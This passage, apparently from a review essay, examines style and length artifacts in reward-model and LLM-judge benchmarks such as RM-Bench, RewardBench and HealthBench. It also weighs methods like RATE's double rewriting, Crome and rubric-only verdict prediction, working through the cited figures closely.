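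The results by area are more informative. On chat, easy and hard accuracy both ended up at about 66%, and the average of easy, normal and hard accuracy rose by about four points, so the model probably did improve there. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, normal accuracy fell from 92.2% to 75.4% and easy accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2%. Here the right answer is a full reply and the wrong one is a refusal, which is often shorter. Wang and colleagues traced most of the decline to a small class of training pairs in which the worse answer was a short refusal.

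They also tried weights based only on length. These pushed hard accuracy above easy accuracy, so the model had started to prefer the plainer style. This would also have looked like progress to someone who checked only hard accuracy.

### What the three styles leave mixed together

The grid doesn't cleanly separate length from Markdown, because the Markdown versions are also longer. Right answers in Markdown average 720 tokens on maths and 385 on safety, while the detailed plain versions average 500 and 172. GPT-4o was told to remove the formatting without changing the content, but it evidently removed some content too. For example, the Markdown answer about Schrödinger's cat explains the box, the Geiger counter and the poison, and the plain version leaves them out.

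The strength of the style change also varies by domain. A short right answer on safety averages 25 tokens, about a fifteenth the length of the Markdown version, while a "short" answer on code averages 503, about three-quarters the length of the Markdown version. Length is therefore not the main reason for low hard accuracy on code. Reward models averaged little better than chance on code over the whole grid, so even a weak style preference could often decide the comparison.

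The styles also differ in how many times GPT-4o rewrote the text. The Markdown version is the original, the plain version was rewritten once, and the short version was rewritten twice. Any other changes that rewriting introduces would count as part of the style effect, a problem that the double-rewriting method RATE tries to solve. But if GPT-4o rewrites right and wrong answers in the same way, these changes can't reveal the label across the whole grid.

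### Traces in the wrong answers themselves

Giving every style to both right and wrong answers balances only style. All three versions of a wrong answer come from the same text, so any artifact of how that text was produced may remain in all three.

Chat is the most worrying area, because its wrong answers went through an extra step that the right ones didn't. Right and wrong answers both average 40 tokens in the short style, but the wrong ones are longer in the detailed style (406 tokens to 351) and with Markdown (489 to 423). Picking the shorter answer should therefore beat chance on chat even when the styles match, though averages can't show by how much. A judge that favours longer answers probably also loses some points in the normal cells, which are supposed to be free of style effects. On maths and code, the average lengths of right and wrong answers in the same style differ by 3% or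 less.

On safety, a simple rule does well without the question: always pick the refusal. It is right on all 284 harmful requests and wrong on all 157 harmless ones, in every style, so its accuracy is

284 / 441 = 64%

A system that also read the other answer could do much better. The refusal is right if the other answer explains how to break into a bank, and wrong if that answer gives tips for a video game. This is a reasonable way to judge, so a high safety score without the question wouldn't necessarily point to an artifact.

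The wrong answers to harmful requests also come from a different model, so authorship is a possible cue in about a fifth of the benchmark. This cue probably adds little, since the content already reveals the label. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reward models built on GPT-4o could favour its style, but that bias matters less where GPT-4o wrote both answers.

### Scoring answers without the question

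No one seems to have published a test that scores the answers in RM-Bench, RewardBench or its successor, RewardBench 2, with the questions removed. However, *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) found a clear leak in RewardBench's maths section, where every right answer puts the final result in a LaTeX box and every wrong one puts it under the heading "# Answer". A program that searches for the box would score 100% on that section without reading the question or checking any maths.

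When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. The reward models had therefore used the cue, or at least preferred the box. They can't have relied on it entirely, because their accuracy would then have fallen close to zero. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes RewardBench scores as nearly saturated and RM-Bench as an effective alternative.

Part of *RewardBench 2* (2025) should resist such shortcuts better. A language model slightly alters a question, and an answer to the altered question is used as the wrong answer to the original. It may be a good answer to the altered question, so a judge needs the original question to reject it. Another part includes answers from models instructed to make subtle factual errors, and these answers could carry the same kind of traces as RM-Bench's chat answers.

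The closest experiment to a question-free test is on maths. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write up to 16 solutions per problem, then had a reward model pick the best with and without being shown the problem. Over four test sets, the solutions picked from 16 were correct 66.5% of the time with the problem and 66.1% without it. The figure was 64.4% when no reward model was used.

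Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is coherent. They may be right, but a worked solution usually repeats most of the problem, so removing the problem takes away less information than it seems to. Changing the numbers in the problem moved the scores much more than removing it did, so the reward model did use the problem when it was there. RM-Bench's maths questions come from the same source as one of the four test sets, and reward models would probably do nearly as well on them without the question.

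Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used a procedure in *Poolwise* that would also work on RM-Bench. They rescored answers after replacing the question with "Please respond.", with nothing, or with an unrelated question of similar length. They used HelpSteer and looked mainly at how scores vary between questions, so their results don't show whether a reward model would still rank a right answer above a wrong one.

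For RM-Bench, the test would need two parts. The first would rescore all six answers to each question under a neutral instruction and fill in the grid again for each area. This would show how much each reward model depends on the question, but background knowledge could still produce a high score, as in the lobster example. The second would train a crude classifier on only the length and word counts of the answers to some questions, then test it on the rest. All six answers to a question would have to stay on the same side of the split, or the classifier could recognise a text it had already seen in another style.

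Style alone scores exactly 50% on the whole grid, so any accuracy the crude classifier had above that would have to come from something else in the answers. The normal cells for chat would be the most interesting but also the noisiest, because with only 129 questions, chance could move the result by up to nine points in either direction.

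## RATE: rewriting twice to cancel the rewriter's own changes

A reward model that scores RM-Bench's short answers higher may be responding to their brevity or to something else that GPT-4o changed while shortening them. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) try to separate the two by rewriting each answer twice, first to change the target feature and then to change it back. They then compare the two rewrites and leave out the original.

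In the lobster example, the rewriter would lengthen "Eight, its like a spider." and then shorten the result, perhaps to "Eight, like a spider." Neither the long nor the short version has the original's apostrophe error, so the error can't affect the comparison.

### Three ways to estimate an effect

To find out how much a reward model values length, one would ideally have a long and a short version of every answer, identical in all other respects. Two such versions are called a counterfactual pair. The difference between their rewards is the effect of length on that answer, and the average over many answers is the average treatment effect:

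E[ R(x, long version) − R(x, short version) ]

Here x is the question and R is the reward. The name comes from experiments such as drug trials, but in this case the treatment is the feature rather than a drug.

A dataset contains only one version of each answer, so the effect has to be estimated. Reber and colleagues compare three ways of doing this:

- The naive estimate is the average reward of the long answers minus the average reward of the short ones.
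- The single-rewrite estimate compares each answer with a version that a language model has lengthened or shortened.
- RATE compares that rewrite with a second rewrite, which restores the original length.

They tried all three on a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to those that did, then had GPT-4o reword each review to switch its first letter between vowel and consonant, and reword it again to switch it back. The reward model FsfairX scored every version. They told GPT-4o to change nothing else, but it also corrected the typos.

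| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It wsa great to see smoe of…" | −7.6 (vowel) | −5.6 (consonant) | −5.6 (vowel) |
| "My girlfriend once brought around…" | −5.2 (consonant) | −5.2 (vowel) | −5.1 (consonant) |

Each estimate subtracts the reward without the vowel from the reward with it. For these two reviews:

- Naive: −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4
- Single rewrite: −2.0 for the first review and 0 for the second, an average of −1.0
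- RATE: 0 for the first review and −0.1 for the second, an average of −0.05

Only the RATE estimate is close to zero. The naive and single-rewrite estimates suggest that the reward model penalizes vowels, when it actually penalizes typos. GPT-4o also changed "girlfriend" to "ex-girlfriend" and kept that change in the second rewrite, so it cancels out too.

The first row also shows how to measure off-target changes through the reward. The original and the twice-rewritten review both start with a vowel, so the two-point difference in their rewards must come from something else. When Reber and colleagues made the same comparison on chatbot answers rewritten for sentiment, the rewards did not return to their original distribution. Even trivial changes can affect the reward. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* that a leading Skywork reward model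 often gives higher rewards to answers with redundant spacing.

### Why the errors cancel

Suppose the reward is the sum of two parts. One part, f, depends on the target feature and on everything the rewriter leaves alone. The other, g, depends on things the rewriter may alter, such as typos. For an answer that starts out with the feature, the three versions have these rewards:

- Original: f(1) + g(e₀)
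- Rewrite: f(0) + g(e₁)
- Rewrite of the rewrite: f(1) + g(e₂)

The effect we want is f(1) − f(0). The two methods give

single rewrite = f(1) − f(0) + g(e₀) − g(e₁)

RATE = f(1) − f(0) + g(e₂) − g(e₁)

In the typo example, e₀ is a text full of typos, while e₁ and e₂ are clean. If e₁ and e₂ follow the same distribution, the last two terms of RATE average out to zero over many answers.

This assumes that the off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the reward without interacting with the target feature. Reber and colleagues present these as sufficient conditions, which show that the method can work but not that it always will.

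The condition on direction is harder to meet than it sounds, because the second rewrite starts from a text that GPT-4o has already tidied. Once the first rewrite has corrected the typos, the second has none to correct, so e₁ and e₂ match. But if each pass makes the prose a little smoother and adds k to the reward, the rewrite gains k and the rewrite of the rewrite gains 2k. RATE is then wrong by k, as much as a single rewrite but in the opposite direction. In the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, text kept losing traces of its origin through five stages of rewriting, although each stage also asked for a new style.

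An error of this kind can still cancel out in the overall average. If half the answers start with the feature and half without it, an error of k raises the feature's estimated effect in one half and lowers it in the other. Errors from single rewrites can cancel too, so single rewrites go wrong mainly when one group needs more tidying, as in the vowel experiment, or when the groups differ in size. Most judge benchmarks edit in only one direction, so their errors don't cancel.

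If the feature does interact with the off-target changes, RATE measures its effect in text that GPT-4o has rewritten. A reward model might score polished answers higher when they are longer, but not rambling ones. RATE would then overstate the effect of length on the scores of rambling originals.

### Length, tone and formatting

Making a text longer may disturb it differently from making it shorter. Reber and colleagues publish eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a set of plain-language explanations from Reddit, with rewards from a model called ArmoRM. The table shows the average difference in reward between the long and short versions of these answers.

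| Original answers | Single rewrite | RATE |
|---|---|---|
| Four short ones | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| Four long ones | 0.009 | 0.000 |

Lengthening the short answers raised their rewards, and shortening them again removed only about a seventh of the gain. A likely reason is that GPT-4o also tidied the writing. For example, one original starts in lower case with "it evolved from the very first first person shooters", and GPT-4o turned it into clean prose. Lengthening can also add useful information, some of which may remain after the shortening.

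Shortening a long answer may remove facts that GPT-4o can't restore when it lengthens the text again. Both rewrites then lack those facts, so comparing them mostly measures the effect of padding. The "effect of length" can therefore mean different things depending on whether the original was long or short. Reber and colleagues calculate separate effects for answers that originally had the feature and answers that didn't, and warn that the two can differ substantially.

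Some off-target changes depend on the direction of the rewrite. One ELI5 answer about stretching contained a placeholder for a missing link, which GPT-4o kept when lengthening the answer and dropped when shortening it. The reward was 0.127 for the long version and 0.138 for the new short one. The missing placeholder may account for part of that difference.

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini add a behaviour to one answer and remove it from another. Two models then rated how cleanly it had made each edit, from 1 to 10. With a plain instruction, additions scored 9.4 from both raters, while removals scored 8.0 and 8.4. Removals improved to 9.3 and 9.2 when the rewriter was shown which passages to change and unclear cases were dropped. The initial gap suggests that removing a feature isn't simply the reverse of adding it. However, the gap doesn't measure only off-target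 changes, since a low rating can also mean that the target behaviour was still there, and one of the raters was GPT-5-mini itself.

Changing the tone causes a different problem, because it often changes the claim too. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, an answer lists what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do for someone. When told to make the answer negative, GPT-4o listed what the degree is "unable to" do. The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o reversed the change. RATE would attribute the whole 0.070 difference between the two rewrites to sentiment, although much of it probably came from making the list false.

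In another example, the original text is a question about what the user means by "task rabbit". When told to make it more positive, GPT-4o replaced the question with an explanation of the service, and it kept the explanation when making the text negative again. RATE handles this case correctly because it cancels changes that remain after the second rewrite. It does not cancel changes that reverse together with the target feature.

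Rewriting twice can also cancel part of the effect being measured. A helpful answer listed five hit songs, and the unhelpful rewrite was "Here are some songs from the 2000s." Asked to make that helpful again, GPT-4o added a friendly opening but no songs. The rewards were 0.102 for the original, 0.059 for the unhelpful rewrite and 0.068 for the second rewrite. RATE therefore estimates the effect of helpfulness on the reward as 0.009, while the single rewrite gives 0.043. The second estimate is surely closer, because the songs were most of what had made the answer helpful and losing them was not an off-target change.

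Reber and colleagues didn't test formatting, but it probably falls somewhere in between. Turning a list into prose adds linking sentences, and turning it back removes them, so these changes reverse with the feature. Content lost in the first rewrite may not come back in the second, and GPT-4o did lose some when it removed the Markdown from RM-Bench's answers.

### Tests with a known answer

In the full vowel experiment, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the share of misspelled words rose, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

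In another test, Reber and colleagues used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model. It scores how positive a text is, so length should have little effect. They reported using 9,374 film reviews, although the counts in their appendix add up to 9,148. They selected reviews to link length and sentiment more and more closely, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate of length's effect changed greatly. The single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but drifted downwards, and the RATE estimate hardly moved.

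They also linked helpfulness to complexity in 5,148 answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings. Both rewriting methods gave nearly constant estimates, and RATE's again varied less.

These results show that RATE resists misleading correlations in a dataset, but they are weaker evidence that it measures the size of an effect correctly. The expected answer was zero in the vowel and sentiment experiments, so a method that erased every effect would have passed both. Helpfulness should have a positive effect, but nobody knows how large. Typos are also an easy case, since GPT-4o tends to correct them whichever direction it rewrites the text.

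### Is length bias mostly an artifact?

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several leading reward models. The naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation, because long answers in the datasets tend to be better in other ways and reward models score them higher for that.

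This also changes the assessment of a reward model that NCSOFT built to correct biases in FsfairX, including its preference for length. By the naive estimates, NCSOFT's model looks much less biased than FsfairX. By RATE's estimates, FsfairX had less length bias to remove, so the improvement is smaller, and NCSOFT's model may have started to penalise complexity.

Length bias is nonetheless real. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues report in *One Bias After Another* that it persists in five high-quality reward models, along with a bias towards the styles of particular language models. A study of four other reward models also found some length bias using pairs made with RATE's own procedure.

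### Flattery, Fluff, and Fog

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to test five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to strengthen the feature, then rewrote the result to weaken it. Three people compared the two rewrites of each answer, and their majority choice served as the human preference.

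The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. They scored the version with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, while people preferred it in 20.9%. The more structured version scored higher in 89.5% of pairs. Without the human comparison, this would have looked like the worst of the five biases, but people usually preferred that version too, so the models' rate alone is poor evidence of bias.

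Counting preferences in this way differs from RATE, whose errors cancel only when rewards are averaged. In a single pair, a chance difference between the two rewrites can change which one the reward model scores higher. If such differences are equally likely to favour either version, they pull the percentages towards 50%, so the true preference may be somewhat stronger than a figure of 60.1% suggests.

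The instructions for weakening a feature don't always mirror those for strengthening it. GPT-4o was told to make an answer vague by mentioning many topics without detail, and to reverse this by exploring the most relevant topic in depth, so the pairs differ in breadth as well as precision. The published instruction for the second rewrite of structure is a copy of the one for removing flattery. This is probably a mistake in the appendix, since the reward models' strong preference suggests that the pairs did differ in structure.

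Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to reduce the biases by further training. They took pairs from the reward models' original training data in which neither answer had the feature, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. The table shows the change in results in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | Preference for the feature | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
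| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon, and the human labels for vagueness came from the researchers themselves.

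As in JudgeBiasBench, the worse answer in each training pair always has both the feature and GPT-4o's edits. A reward model could therefore have learned to penalize traces of GPT-4o's editing. Double rewriting has the advantage that this wouldn't explain the model's test results, because GPT-4o had rewritten both answers in the test. It doesn't rule out that the model learned to penalize the feature itself. The results for structure hint at this, since the models and people mostly agreed before training and agreed slightly less afterward.

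He and colleagues also add unwanted features only to rejected answers, but test the reward models on JudgeBiasBench. FsfairX's score rose from 62.6% to 70.4% after this training, and to 65.1% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. Because most of the test has the same layout as the training data, either kind of learned penalty could have contributed to the gain.

### Crome: training on imperfect rewrites

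Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, accept that rewrites are imperfect and try to limit the damage through their choice of training pairs. Their method, Crome, has a language model list the qualities that should matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance. The model then either improves a weak answer or worsens a good one on one of these qualities. Crome labels an improved answer as better than its original and a worsened answer as worse, so both preferred and rejected answers contain the rewriter's traces. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, the traces alone can't predict the label.

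Crome also includes pairs of answers attached to an unrelated question and labelled as a tie. In the lobster example, the "ten" and "eight" answers might appear under a question about French cooking. A reward model that ignores the question and picks the answer with fewer typos gets these pairs wrong. These pairs apply the idea behind partial-input baselines to training. However, a model could still learn to check whether the answers fit the question and use the shortcut only when they do.

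On RewardBench, a Gemma 2 9B model that compares answers in pairs scored 81.2% after ordinary training, 82.5% with an earlier method called RRM, and 87.8% with Crome. Much of the gain over RRM came from safety, where accuracy rose from 74.7% to 87.1%. When the model scored answers one at a time, Crome's overall lead over RRM shrank to two points, and Crome did worse than RRM on the hard chat questions.

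RewardBench's maths section has the LaTeX leak described earlier, so results on reWordBench, which alters the answers' surface features, are more informative. The pairwise Crome model beat the competing models on 21 of reWordBench's 23 kinds of alteration. Srivastava and colleagues recreated reWordBench themselves because it hadn't been released.

They also compared different kinds of tied pairs, and every kind improved on training without ties. Ties that used unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best results came from rewriting the worse answer to match the content of the better one and calling the two a tie. They were wary of treating an answer and its paraphrase as a tie, because paraphrasing can accidentally change the quality.

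The theoretical argument for Crome assumes ideal counterfactuals in which only one relevant quality changes. Crome's training data consists of ordinary model rewrites, so the argument doesn't cover this problem.

### Single rewrites and placebo edits in 2026

Newer methods still often compare an original with a single rewrite. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) does this to find which judges in a panel react to surface features, then reduces the influence of those reactions on the combined score. It had the best result on 11 of 12 datasets. Off-target changes may do less harm here than in a benchmark, since a judge swayed by tidier prose probably deserves less influence anyway. But if a rewrite really improves an answer, a judge that scores it higher will look biased. Shin and Sala's analysis requires such errors to be small compared with the effect of the target feature.

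RewardExplainer checks single rewrites in both directions. It counts an explanation of a reward model's preference as fully confirmed only if adding the behaviour raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward. Additions succeeded more often than removals in 21 of 24 comparisons. This would happen if rewriting itself raised the reward slightly, but it could also mean that removals are harder to carry out. Requiring both results guards against a rewriter that improves every text it edits, but it doesn't correct the size of the measured effect.

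In *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026), one language model rewrites retrieved documents before another answers a question from them. The paper uses a subtraction similar to RATE's to test whether the rewriting helps because the new text contains the answer. One edit masks the answer, and a placebo edit masks something else. Subtracting the placebo's effect removes the disturbance caused by masking itself. A neutral rewrite could serve as the placebo for a judge benchmark, without RATE's assumption that the disturbance is the same in both directions.

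## Predicting a judge's verdict from the rubric alone

The artifacts described so far are in the texts that a judge or detector evaluates. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) looked for artifacts in the grading instructions. They adapted the hypothesis-only baseline by training a classifier to predict a judge's verdict from the rubric, without the answer.

### Grading with a rubric

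A rubric is a list of criteria for grading the answer to a particular question. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, uses criteria that physicians wrote. Each criterion has a number of points, positive for something a good answer should contain and negative for an error. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met. As Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, explain, the answer's score is

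points for all the criteria met / total of the positive points

Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for advising an ambulance, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted and −4 for recommending antibiotics. An answer that advises both an ambulance and antibiotics scores (5 − 4) / 8 = 0.125. A good answer should leave negative criteria "not met".

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works in much the same way. It pairs 101 research questions with 2,593 criteria, all written by people.

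### What the classifier could predict

Bagaria and colleagues had four small models (Gemma, Llama, and the medical models MedGemma and MedLLaMA) answer HealthBench's questions. Qwen2.5-7B graded all the answers, producing verdicts for each model on about 43,000 criteria from the main set and 11,000 from a harder set. ResearchRubrics added about 2,500 each for Gemma and Llama. They trained the classifier, a medical-text language model called PubMedBERT, on 80% of the criteria and tested it on the rest.

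Qwen gave most criteria the same verdict, so a classifier could score well by always guessing that one. Bagaria and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They either made mistakes on the rarer verdict count for more in training, or dropped examples of the commoner verdict until the two were equally frequent. They also reported balanced accuracy, which is

(share of "met" verdicts predicted correctly + share of "not met" verdicts predicted correctly) / 2

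Always guessing the same verdict gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, however common that verdict is.

| Answers by | Most common verdict, main set | Most common verdict, hard set | Classifier's accuracy | Classifier's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 89.4% | 76.0% | 82.6% | 80.1% |
| Llama | 88.1% | 79.3% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| MedGemma | 83.4% | 78.3% | 88.6% | 86.7% |
| MedLLaMA | 78.3% | 88.4% | 90.0% | 88.1% |

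The paper doesn't say which set the classifier's results come from, but their confidence intervals are too narrow for the hard set, which has roughly 2,200 test criteria. If the results come from the main set, the classifier was less accurate for Gemma and Llama than always guessing the most common verdict, although the paper says it stayed above that baseline on every measure. Balancing normally lowers accuracy because it makes a classifier predict the rarer verdict more often. The balanced accuracies are the fairer measure, and they are far above 50%.

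The exact figures are less certain. The paper reports five measures for each of the four models, once as averages over five training runs and once on separate test data. All 20 pairs match to three decimal places, so one column was probably copied from the other. Another table lists the same classifier's accuracy for MedGemma as 79.2%, 9.4 points lower than in the first table, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

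The general result is probably sound. A much simpler classifier based on word frequencies also beat the baseline, and classifiers trained on either HealthBench set stayed above 50% on the other. Bagaria and colleagues report a similar pattern on ResearchRubrics.

Repeated criteria may have helped the classifier a little. According to *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), 34 criteria that appear in many conversations make up 14.1% of HealthBench's rubric lines. Bagaria and colleagues don't mention keeping identical lines together when they split the data. If they didn't, the classifier could have memorised how often Qwen passed each one.

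### Some criteria are harder to meet

The correct verdict can be partly predicted from the rubric whenever some criteria are harder to meet than others, although Bagaria and colleagues argue that it "should not be recoverable from the rubric alone". Suppose 90% of answers advise seeing a doctor and 20% give the right starting dose of a drug. A classifier that always predicts "met" for the first criterion and "not met" for the second is right 85% of the time, even if the judge never makes a mistake.

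SNLI's labels are about equally common by design, so without artifacts the hypothesis alone would reveal little about the label. HealthBench's criteria were not chosen so that half the answers would meet them, so a criterion alone may help predict the verdict even without artifacts.

Physicians' verdicts are also predictable from the rubric alone. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on the 34 shared criteria. The criterion explained 15.8% of the variation in verdicts, and the physician only 2.4%. A criterion's pass rate typically differed from the average of 76% by about 17 points. A classifier given each criterion's pass rate could therefore reach a balanced accuracy of roughly 70%.

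The classifier's 80% to 88% is higher, but this doesn't show that Qwen relied on the rubric's wording. Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation and probably vary more in difficulty than the 34 general ones. The answers also came from different models.

The words that predicted Qwen's verdicts also fit this explanation. Criteria marked "not met" were longer on average, and a criterion that asks for both a drug and its dose is harder to meet than one that asks only for the drug. Criteria marked "not met" also contained "fail" and "not" more often. Some of these may be negative criteria, such as "Fails to mention an ambulance", which a decent answer should not meet. Bagaria and colleagues don't mention negative points or say how they handled them.

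Other researchers predict a model's success on purpose. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) tests systems that predict from a question alone whether a language model will answer it correctly. Some of its questions are multiple-choice with a fixed answer key, so a biased judge can't explain successful predictions on them.

The rubric-only result would be more informative if it were compared with the result of training the same classifier on physicians' verdicts about the same answers. If the rubric predicted Qwen's verdicts much better than it predicted the physicians', Qwen might be relying on the rubric's wording. But part of the gap could arise because physicians disagree with each other, which makes their verdicts harder to predict.

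Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established a cause. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) nevertheless cites them as showing that rubric wording "can drive judge scores".

### Changing the answer or the criterion

To rule out difficulty as the explanation, Bagaria and colleagues ran two further tests on HealthBench. In one, they kept the question and criterion fixed and had Mistral-7B write an answer meant to meet the criterion and another meant to violate it. Qwen graded each answer separately, with these results for 493 pairs:

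| Verdicts | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed as expected | 186 | 37.7% |
| Reversed the wrong way | 88 | 17.8% |
| "Met" both times | 107 | 21.7% |
| "Not met" both times | 112 | 22.7% |

This result of 37.7% is poor, but it is above the 25% a judge would get by tossing a coin for each answer. Qwen marked the criterion as met for 59% of the answers meant to meet it and 40% of those meant to violate it.

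If Qwen had relied on the rubric alone, it would have given both answers the same verdict. It did so in 44.4% of pairs, but reliance on the rubric can't explain the 17.8% in which the verdicts reversed the wrong way. Random variation may account for some of these. Bagaria and colleagues list a temperature of 1.0 for all their model queries, which lets a model's output vary from run to run. They don't report grading the same answers twice, but when Hisada and colleagues did so with another judge, 7.3% of verdicts changed.

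Negative criteria could produce wrong-way reversals too. If a criterion reads "Fails to mention an ambulance", Mistral might try to satisfy it by writing a good answer that does mention one. Qwen would then be correct to mark the criterion as not met.

In the other test, Bagaria and colleagues kept the answer fixed and had Mistral reverse the criterion. They used 1,000 conversations, with answers from Gemma and Llama. The judge's verdict reversed in 16.8% of Gemma's pairs and 32.2% of Llama's. They conclude that the judge tracks changes in the criterion poorly.

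Reversing a criterion doesn't always reverse the correct verdict. For example, an answer that only describes where lobsters live meets neither "says that a lobster has ten legs" nor the reversed version, "says that a lobster does not have ten legs", so a good judge should answer "not met" to both. Qwen answered "not met" to both versions in 82.4% of Gemma's pairs and 64.7% of Llama's. The paper gives no examples of reversed criteria, so it is unclear how many of these verdicts were correct.

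Qwen also said "met" so rarely that a high reversal rate was impossible. For Gemma's answers, it said "met" 51 times with one version of the criteria and 133 times with the other. Even if no answer had met both versions, the verdict could have reversed in at most

(51 + 133) / 1,000 = 18.4%

of pairs. If the two verdicts had been completely unrelated, about 17.0% would have reversed, almost exactly the 16.8% observed. For Llama's answers, unrelated verdicts would give 32.7%, against 32.2% observed. So the difference between Gemma and Llama mostly reflects how often Qwen said "met".

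An answer that meets a criterion should not also meet its opposite, yet Qwen marked both the original criterion and Mistral's reversal as met for 8 of Gemma's answers and 31 of Llama's. In each case, either Qwen was wrong or Mistral hadn't really reversed the criterion.

### When the edit fails

The same uncertainty affects both tests. If Mistral's "violating" answer still meets the criterion, a good judge returns "met" for both answers, and Bagaria and colleagues count this as a failure to respond.

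Suppose a share e of the pairs are faulty in this way and never produce the expected reversal. If the judge's true reversal rate on the sound pairs is r, the measured rate is

(1 − e) × r

so dividing the measured rate by 1 − e recovers r. The table shows the results for several assumed values of e.

| Assumed share of faulty pairs | Answer changed | Criterion reversed, Gemma | Criterion reversed, Llama |
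|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 17% | 32% |
| 20% | 47% | 21% | 40% |
| 40% | 63% | 28% | 54% |
| 50% | 75% | 34% | 64% |

If 40% of the pairs are faulty, a judge that scores 38% on changed answers would have responded correctly to 63% of the sound pairs. This estimate may be too high, because random verdicts would sometimes produce the expected reversal on faulty pairs too. If that happened in a quarter of the faulty pairs, the estimate would drop to 46%.

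Failure rates of this size are plausible for a small model. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had language models edit texts so that the correct label would change, then asked people to label the results. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the edit failed in 13% to 24% of news articles and 27% to 53% of film reviews, but never in SNLI pairs. Each figure comes from 45 texts, and Mistral wasn't tested. Writing an answer that meets a medical criterion may be harder than these edits, and a pair is faulty if either answer is wrong. If Mistral got each answer right 80% of the time independently, 36% of the pairs would be faulty.

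Rewriting a rubric can also change more than intended. When Sharma and colleagues had a language model expand their criteria with qualifiers and examples, agreement between the judge and people fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, where 1 is perfect.

Bagaria and colleagues say they manually inspected the pairs in both tests to confirm that the intended contrast was there. They don't report how many pairs they read, who read them or how many edits had failed. The totals suggest that they discarded few pairs. They started with 500 conversations in the answer test and report 493 valid pairs. In the criterion test, the counts add up to 1,000 for Gemma and 999 for Llama. Either Mistral-7B reversed almost every criterion correctly, or the check didn't remove the failures. They acknowledge that faulty answers may have contributed to the first result.

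*FaithformBench* (2026) shows one way to handle this. It used a language model to alter 12,784 steps of mathematical reasoning to make them invalid. Three other models judged that 97.8% of the edits had worked, and people who checked a sample mostly agreed. Excluding every edit judged to have failed changed none of the main scores by more than 0.01. The same calculation for the 493 answer pairs would show how much of the 62.3% failure rate is due to Qwen.

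Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, had people review every error that GPT-4-Turbo inserted into an answer. The reviewers marked each edit as valid, invalid or too harmless to deserve a lower score. The five LLM judges still missed, on average, more than half of the errors marked valid. So Qwen, a small model from the same year, could well be as unresponsive as Bagaria and colleagues believe, but Bagaria and colleagues' test doesn't establish it.

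Using a fixed rule to make the edits avoids failed edits. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed only the numbers in a rubric, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same grade as before, once a score s on the reversed five-point scale is converted back to 6 − s. They also repeated the original grading to measure how much the judge's grades vary when the rubric stays the same.

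On a set of news summaries, Gemma 4 31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time when nothing changed and 80.8% when the scale was reversed. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 86.2% and 81.9%. Reversal lowered Gemma's agreement by 17 points and GPT-5.4's by only four, although the two judges had similar agreement on the reversed scale. Any extra disagreement comes from the judge and not from a rewriter, but this test can't show whether a judge detects that a criterion now means the opposite.

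## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to audit a benchmark

The table compares the eight cases. The percentages in different rows aren't comparable because the strength of the baselines and the accuracy of guessing both vary.

| Case | Who or what produced the text | Both sides rewritten? | Does the target feature predict the label? | Partial-input test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
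| SNLI and its GPT-4 version | Crowd workers, later GPT-4, wrote hypotheses to fit a label | No | No target feature | Hypothesis only | 72% on the workers' text, 96% on GPT-4's (guessing: 33%) |
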